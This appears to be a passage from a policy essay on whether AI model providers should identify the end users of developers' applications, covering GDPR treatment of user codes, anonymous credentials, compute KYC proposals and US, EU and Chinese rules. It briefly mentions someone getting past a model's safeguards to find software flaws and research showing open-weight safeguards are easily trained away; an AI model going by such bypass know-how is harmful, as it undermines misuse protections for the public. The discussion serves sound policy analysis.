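The provider has a better argument if the hash is keyed, because the provider doesn't have the key or need the student's name. But the EDPB's draft poses three problems for that argument.

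The EDPB uses "identify" to mean distinguishing someone from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In its closest example, it considers people identified when an advertising company receives their pseudonyms from several websites, links them and chooses advertisements for each person. A provider that blocks one student's identifier and answers everyone else is also treating her differently, although it may know her from only one application.

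The provider also sends the code back to the developer. Under the draft, data can be personal for a company that passes it to someone who can identify the person. OpenAI does this deliberately in its notices, because the developer has to be able to find the account.

Finally, the provider may be able to obtain the user's name through legal channels. The EDPB counts legal channels for obtaining additional information as a realistic means of identification. The provider's contractual promise not to seek the name wouldn't be enough to rule this out, because the EDPB treats such promises only as a supplement to technical measures.

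| Who holds the code | Plain hash of an email address | Keyed hash or random code |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Personal data | Personal data |
| Provider, acting for the developer | Personal data, under the EDPB's draft | Personal data, under the EDPB's draft |
| Provider, acting for its own purposes | Almost certainly personal data | Probably personal data if it blocks individual users or reports them to the developer, but open to dispute |

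The provider could reply that the first difficulty would also apply to the SRB's codes, which distinguished one shareholder's comments from another's. The Court still thought that such data might not be personal for the recipient. The cases may differ because Deloitte had no dealings with the shareholders, whereas a provider can refuse to answer a particular student.

If the data is personal, the provider needs a legal basis for keeping it and has to respect the student's rights over it. But if she asked OpenAI for a copy of all the data it held about her, OpenAI couldn't find it without her code, which she has probably never seen.

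### What European law leaves open

The EDPB's 2026 text is a draft, open for comment until 30 October. Its rule about processors has already drawn criticism. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* says it is hard to follow why the same data should be anonymous when an independent company receives it but fully regulated when a processor does. The EDPB argues that companies could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing their work.

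The EDPB is also revising its older guidelines on pseudonyms after the SRB judgment. It consulted 115 participants in December 2025 as part of that work, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

The law may change. Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* recounts that in November 2025 the European Commission proposed that data shouldn't count as personal for an organization that can't realistically identify the person. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a different position in October 2026. It would keep the present definition and add an article explaining when pseudonymous data is personal, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The Council's position is a negotiating one, so the final text could differ.

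### Proof of good standing without a name

All the codes so far come from the developer. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have been working on credentials that users could hold themselves, which could ease the trade-off between blocking people across applications and keeping their activities separate.

The student would show her passport once to an issuer, perhaps a government agency or a bank. Her phone would create a secret number, and the issuer would sign it without seeing it, like signing a paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Her phone could later prove to a provider that it held a signed number without revealing the number. Even if the issuer and the provider compared records, they couldn't tell which verified person was asking for help with chemistry.

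This alone would show that she was verified, but it wouldn't let the provider tell her from other verified users. Her phone could therefore also compute a code from the secret number and the application's name. She would have one lasting code in the tutoring application and an unrelated one in the symptom diary, and the proof would show that she hadn't invented either. The provider would no longer have to take the developer's word that a code belonged to one verified person.

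To make a block apply across applications, the provider could publish a list of blocked codes. Before a user got a response from an application such as a symptom diary, her phone would have to prove that none of the listed codes came from its secret number, which a blocked user's phone couldn't do. The provider would learn that she wasn't on the list, but not which other applications she had used.

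A good deal depends on the issuer:

- It has to check documents properly and give each person only one credential, or a blocked person could return with a second.
- It needs a way to replace a lost phone's credential without giving the owner a clean record.
- It has to serve a large number of people. If only 12 people have a credential from a particular issuer, proving that you hold one narrows the search to 12.
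- It has to include people without a passport, or they lose access to anything that requires the credential.

Someone would also have to run the list and hear appeals. A mistaken block on the vaccine researcher would apply in every application that used the list, and she would have to contest it without the provider being able to look up her name. A credential also can't prevent her from lending her phone to a colleague or typing her name into a question.

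Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes accepting such credentials from the users of other companies' applications.

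## Whether providers should have to know the end user

OpenAI recommends user identifiers but lets developers leave them out, and a verified company can still serve visitors who never give a name. Some researchers and lawmakers want to make identification compulsory, at least for the most capable models. The Cato Institute thinks such broad duties would hinder speech, slow innovation and endanger privacy. The first proposals concerned companies that rent out computers, which are one step further from the end user.

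### Identifying the customers of data centres

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, wanted the US government to make cloud companies identify the customers who train the largest AI models. They were concerned partly that Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips over the internet after the United States had restricted sales of those chips to them. They also wanted the government to hear early about models that might be dangerous. Under their scheme, a cloud company would keep records on any customer whose job passed a set amount of computation, look for fraud, and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. They argued that rented chips are easier to control than sold ones because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after shipping it.

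In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies, including verifying what customers were doing and sometimes refusing to serve them. They thought this was feasible without much intrusion. A cloud company could probably use billing records and basic data about its hardware to work out whether a customer was training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing the job had used. It wouldn't have to read the customer's code or data.

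Neither proposal covers the tutoring company. Egan and Heim leave out running finished models, and Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to ready-made models, though they say their methods could help regulate those too. Ansari thinks the same companies could in principle check customers at this later stage, but notes that API requests are small, very numerous and often generated by programs.

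| | One large training run | The tutoring company's requests |
|---|---|---|
| Likely culprit | The customer who rents the machines | Perhaps one of 50,000 users |
| Price | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | A fraction of a cent each |
| Warning sign | The amount of computing, which the cloud company measures anyway | The meaning of the text |
| Time to react | Often weeks | Seconds |

The two cases differ greatly on cost alone. Suppose an identity check costs $2 and the student's 20 questions a month cost the tutoring company four cents. Checking her would cost as much as answering her questions for more than four years. A $10,000 investigation of a customer about to spend $50 million on training would add only 0.02% to the bill. These figures are invented, but no realistic ones would close the gap.

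Monitoring for misuse also intrudes more on privacy when an API provider does it than when a cloud company does. A cloud company can notice a huge training run by counting chip-hours, but an API provider can't recognise a dangerous question unless software or a person reads it.

### The argument for a requirement

The best case for compulsory identification concerns only the most capable models, with which one person might do great harm. It combines verified customers with a code for each user, and it depends on six premises:

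1. Serious misuse shows in a person's pattern of requests.
2. Developers can tell their users apart.
3. Developers will report those users truthfully.
4. Someone can act on the result.
5. People bent on misuse can't easily go elsewhere.
6. The cost in privacy and exclusion is acceptable.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describes how a lab might vet users. The lab would first decide which purposes justify access to a capability that could help both researchers and attackers. An applicant would explain why she wanted access, much as scientists at many universities submit a protocol before they start risky research. The lab could then check her government ID, look for her on terrorist lists and in news reports, and screen her past queries for signs that she would try to get around its safeguards. After approving her, it would monitor whether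 her requests matched her stated purpose.

In Google DeepMind's proposal, the lab deals directly with the applicant. The tutoring company's students don't deal directly with the lab, so the argument also needs the two premises about developers.

### Patterns of requests

In experiments, detectors caught more attacks when they were given a user's whole history. Banks also rely on patterns in customer behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* lists warning signs from finance that a lab could borrow, such as activity well above the customer's expected needs, an abrupt change in behaviour, or a new account owner.

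The Cato Institute objects that innocent and malicious users can produce the same patterns of requests. It imagines two people entering the same prompt to map the services a network exposes. One is looking for weaknesses on behalf of a rural hospital system, and the other belongs to a ransomware crew. Their later requests might also match, because a good tester spends weeks doing what an intruder would do.

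Supporters can answer that this is why they want verification as well as codes, since the hospital can confirm that it hired the tester. Cato expects such questions to "filter for candor, more so than criminality", because honest firms will disclose everything while criminals will only pretend to. That objection is strong against a questionnaire but weaker against a phone call to the hospital. A provider could make such calls for a few hundred security firms, but not for every user of every application built on its models.

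### What developers gain by reporting

Any application with a log-in can already tell one account from another. Free previews and anonymous services such as Duck.ai are exceptions, but they don't defeat the case for identifying end users, because a provider could withhold its most dangerous capabilities from them and still offer them the rest of its models. A shared family account is harder to deal with, but an identifier for the family still attributes traffic much more precisely than one API key for 50,000 people.

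Honest developers have a reason to send accurate codes, because these protect their other users from a suspension. The codes also take very little work to send, and the students never see them.

Identity checks, however, drive some users away. Suppose each of the 50,000 students pays $5 a month, giving the company $250,000 in monthly revenue. A seven-day suspension would cost it about $58,000. If an identity check made 5% of the students leave, the company would lose $12,500 every month. Even a check that prevented every suspension would pay for itself only if the company otherwise expected at least one about every five months. Most tutoring companies presumably expect suspensions less often than that, so they have a commercial reason to send codes rather than ask for passports.

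If the checks are worth having, there is a case for requiring them by law. When every tutoring company has to check its users, a student can't avoid the check by moving to a rival, and no company loses customers by being careful. A dishonest company could still send invented user codes. Verifying the company's owners helps a little, because if the provider catches the company and bans it, they will find it harder to start again than an anonymous customer would.

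### Acting on the result

A provider can block a code or close an account without going to court. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses this point to help argue for KYC checks, which would let a lab withdraw access from anyone who tried to get around its safeguards.

The Cato Institute thinks banking shows how badly a more ambitious kind of enforcement can go, one in which companies collect information and the government uses it to catch criminals. In one year, complying with American bank-reporting rules cost $59 billion and produced 28 million reports, but the tax authority opened only 275 investigations as a result, or one for about every 102,000 reports and $215 million spent. Congress has tried to reduce the paperwork since 1994, when it told the Treasury to cut reports of cash transactions by at least 30%, but Cato considers those efforts a failure.

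The comparison probably makes banking look worse than it is. Other agencies also investigate financial crime, and the figures leave out people who decided not to launder money through a bank. Still, Cato has a good point about incentives. A lab that is penalized for missing a risky customer, but not for reporting a harmless one, will report every borderline case. The authorities would then have to search through many reports to find the few useful ones. Some reports would concern people in countries where an American subpoena has little force, and Cato fears that understaffed authorities would pursue start-ups instead.

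Cato would rather start with heavier penalties for cybercrime, more funding for investigators and better security at likely targets. These could all help, but none would let a provider cut off an abusive user partway through a series of requests. A user code lets a provider do that without knowing the user's name, filing a report or involving a government agency. The banking figures are therefore stronger evidence against compulsory reporting than against compulsory codes.

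Some bank customers split their deposits into smaller sums to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, and Congress made that a crime. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites the law as an example of penalising evasion that labs could follow. Cato instead sees a cycle in which evaders and regulators keep adapting to each other, and expects evasion to be cheaper and much harder to detect with AI.

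### Going elsewhere

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, where no provider sees the requests. The model may come with safeguards, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites research showing that anyone with the model's files can easily remove those safeguards with further training. If an open-weight model is good enough for someone's intended misuse, checks on API customers won't stop them.

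The Cato Institute expects honest people to leave too. Security researchers and journalists often ask how an attack works so they can defend against it or write about it. If they think the government might read their questions, some will stop asking and others will move to foreign or open-weight tools. The provider would then lose honest users without learning more about the dishonest ones. Cato doesn't measure how many people would do this or how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

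That lag determines what a requirement can achieve. Suppose a new closed model is the first that can find a certain kind of software flaw, and an open-weight model can do the same nine months later. Checks on the closed model would give defenders nine months to find and repair those flaws before everyone had the tool, and a great deal of software can be fixed in that time. Nine months would help less with a new way to make a virus more dangerous, because vaccines and stockpiles can take years. If the lag were two months, the checks might not be worth the trouble in either case.

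The lag also has to be measured on the dangerous task itself, because a model can trail badly on general tests and still be good enough at that task. In June 2026, after someone got past the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and used it to find a few software flaws, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic was defending its product, but if it was right, a check on Fable's users would not have stopped anyone from finding those particular flaws.

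Customer checks might lengthen the lag between closed and open-weight models. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which Anthropic accused of training on Claude's answers, both publish open-weight models. If those answers helped as much as Anthropic thinks, keeping such customers out would slow their models down. Providers could get this benefit by verifying customers and linking their accounts, without knowing anything about the tutoring company's students.

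### Privacy and exclusion

Supporters of know-your-customer (KYC) checks often present them as a way to give legitimate users more access. Without them, supporters argue, a lab that fears misuse has to refuse dangerous-looking questions from everyone, including vaccine researchers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) suggests that university virologists could verify themselves, use capabilities that the lab withholds from others, and lose access if they broke the terms. Similarly, US guidance already recommends that companies selling made-to-order DNA screen each order for dangerous sequences and check that the buyer is a legitimate member of the scientific community.

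The Cato Institute worries about the information the lab would collect. A security firm that explains its work to get access may reveal its plans or its clients' unrepaired flaws. The law would create a store of thousands of such explanations, from which a thief could learn which firms were probing which systems and where the weak points were. Banks must keep the records covered by their reporting law for five years, and Cato suspects that regulators would want AI companies to do the same.

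A lab could reduce this danger by recording that an applicant passed verification and deleting her details, though it would then have less information for an investigation if she later misused the model. A user code that only the developer can match to a name exposes much less than identity details do.

Identity checks are most likely to exclude people who have no documents or have good reason not to show them. The benefit of checking who asks about chemistry homework is far too small to justify shutting out the tutoring company's students. But it may be reasonable to make a few adults prove where they work before a model helps them alter viruses.

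### Three rules compared

| | Voluntary identifiers | Identifiers for high-risk capabilities only | Identity checks for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student | Notices nothing | Notices nothing unless software misjudges her question | Shows a document or loses access |
| The vaccine researcher | May meet refusals or a block | Can prove who she is and get answers | Shows a document, but may still meet refusals |
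| A harmful user of an honest application | Provider can block one user if the developer sends codes | Provider can block one user | Provider or developer may also know a name |
| The developer | Decides for itself | Has to send codes and perhaps arrange checks | Has to check every user |
| Main weakness | Careless and dishonest developers can opt out | Someone has to define "high-risk" | Very many people give up privacy to catch a few |

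*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes two ways that identification for high-risk capabilities could work. A lab could run two versions of a model and reserve the one with the dangerous capability for vetted users. Or it could offer everyone the same model and check for permission only when a request needed that capability. The second design suits applications better. The student could ask about acids for years without being checked. The vaccine researcher would have to prove who she was on her first evening, but she could then carry on in the same literature assistant, and the provider would know from her code that she had already passed.

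No provider seems to offer this to the users of other companies' applications. OpenAI's Daybreak, which comes closest, bars approved customers from putting its cybersecurity models into products for the public.

The Cato Institute doubts that anyone can define the high-risk category. "Cyber-related activity" might include repairing one's own software, and Cato expects officials to define the category too broadly because they are frightened of AI hacking. Some companies might then give up security work to avoid the scrutiny. But providers already have to draw such a line when they set their classifiers to refuse some questions. A permission check would give honest people a way to get answers that the classifiers would otherwise refuse. Cato accepts KYC when a lab gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems, so the disagreement is over how much further KYC should extend.

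The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, shows what checks for everyone could look like, although it is about age rather than misuse. According to IBTimes UK's *What Is GUARD Act?* (2026), it would make every user of an AI chatbot prove their age with a government ID, a face scan or financial records, and it defines chatbots so broadly that homework tools and customer-support systems would count. Parents couldn't approve access for their children, and users wrongly judged too young would have no clear way to object. A Senate committee approved the bill 22–0 in the spring of 2026.

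If it became law, the tutoring company might have to check 50,000 documents or faces. OpenAI could still receive the students' questions with no names or codes, because proving a student's age to the company doesn't show OpenAI which requests came from the same student. The students would give up the most privacy, and OpenAI would be no better at spotting a pattern of misuse.

For the most capable models, the best of these options seems to be requiring user codes, verifying organizations, and checking permission for a short list of dangerous capabilities. Most of the premises are plausible for these models, and few people would have to show an identity document. For other models, user codes take little enough effort to recommend, but the case for requiring names is weak.

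### US rules on chips and clouds

Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The federal measures closest to a know-your-customer duty concern chips and the companies that rent them out.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep an account. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same, according to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* describes a separate duty to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

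The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policy, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. One of the two executive orders behind it is no longer in force. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let cloud companies report suspicious customers voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would be a modest step if a compulsory scheme already existed.

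BIS (2026) then took a different approach and issued a rule to stop companies in restricted countries from renting the chips they may not buy. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China or another restricted country (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch.

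The rule's know-your-customer part requires suppliers to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from restricted countries and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). This part also covers customers who train or supply models for companies in those countries, so an AI provider that served a Chinese company on a very large scale might have to answer questions about it. The tutoring company's million short questions a month would need only a tiny share of 750 chips.

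The rule may face a challenge. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, and it had supported a bill to give the agency power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but it still needed Senate approval at the time, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026).

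### An order about nationality

For about three weeks in the summer of 2026, an American provider had a legal reason to know who its end users were. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, so it switched both models off for everyone.

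The order also covered people without Claude accounts. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that they might also have to control API calls from internal tools and automated agents if foreign staff could reach the models that way. If the tutoring company had used Fable 5, Anthropic could have learned a manager's nationality from the manager's passport, but neither the passport nor the user codes would have shown the students' nationalities.

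A fair argument for KYC is that a provider that knows nothing about its users can obey such an order only by cutting them all off. But the government and Anthropic settled the matter without passport checks. The government first let trusted American organizations use Mythos again, then lifted most of the remaining restrictions after Anthropic added safeguards that blocked most uses of the technique that had prompted the order.

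### Bills and state laws

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would make developers of the most capable models publish information, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Saxena mentions no duty to identify customers or users. Companies that only use other companies' models, such as the tutoring company, would have the lightest duties. In September, a sponsor of the wider package hoped for a hearing in November.

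The bill would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. California's 2025 law requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's is similar. Neither law requires providers to verify API customers or identify end users.

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Ansari found that this threshold, like its American and British counterparts, creates no duty about individual requests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties. For models with systemic risk, its examples of safety measures include limiting API access to vetted users and filtering the model's inputs and outputs. A provider that signs the code may therefore vet its API customers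 or choose other measures, but the code doesn't require it to identify the people those customers serve.

China comes closest to requiring providers to know the end user. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, cover services that generate text, images, sound or video. A company that offers such a service must confirm its users' real identities, for example with a phone number or an identity-card number, before letting them publish anything through it. A phone number is enough because Chinese carriers register numbers to identified people. Separate rules on generative AI, from August 2023, require companies to act against users who break the law with their services, and to keep records and report those users to the authorities.

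China's deep-synthesis rules assign the identity check to the company that offers the service to the public. If the tutoring company operated in China and let students publish what they made, it would have to know who they were. The rules don't require it to pass the students' names to the company whose model it uses.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Computing customer | API customer | End user |
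|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal on cloud customers (2024) | Apparently never finalised | Foreign customers | No | No |
| US rule on remote access to chips (2026) | In force | Yes, above the threshold | Only if it brings a data centre's customer within the rule | No |
| GUARD Act | Senate bill | No | No | Yes, for age |
| FRONTIER Act | House bill | None reported | None reported | None reported |
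| California and New York frontier laws | Enacted | No | No | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | No | Vetting is one option | No |
| China's deep-synthesis rules | In force | No | No separate check | Yes, before publishing through a service |

A provider may still ask developers for information about their end users where the law doesn't require it to. A US law on electronic communications restricts companies from reading what their users write, but LawAI, a legal research institute, describes exceptions for consent, the ordinary course of business, protecting the provider's rights and property, and emergencies. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore probably require user identifiers in its API contracts, and a developer who objected would have to use another company's model.
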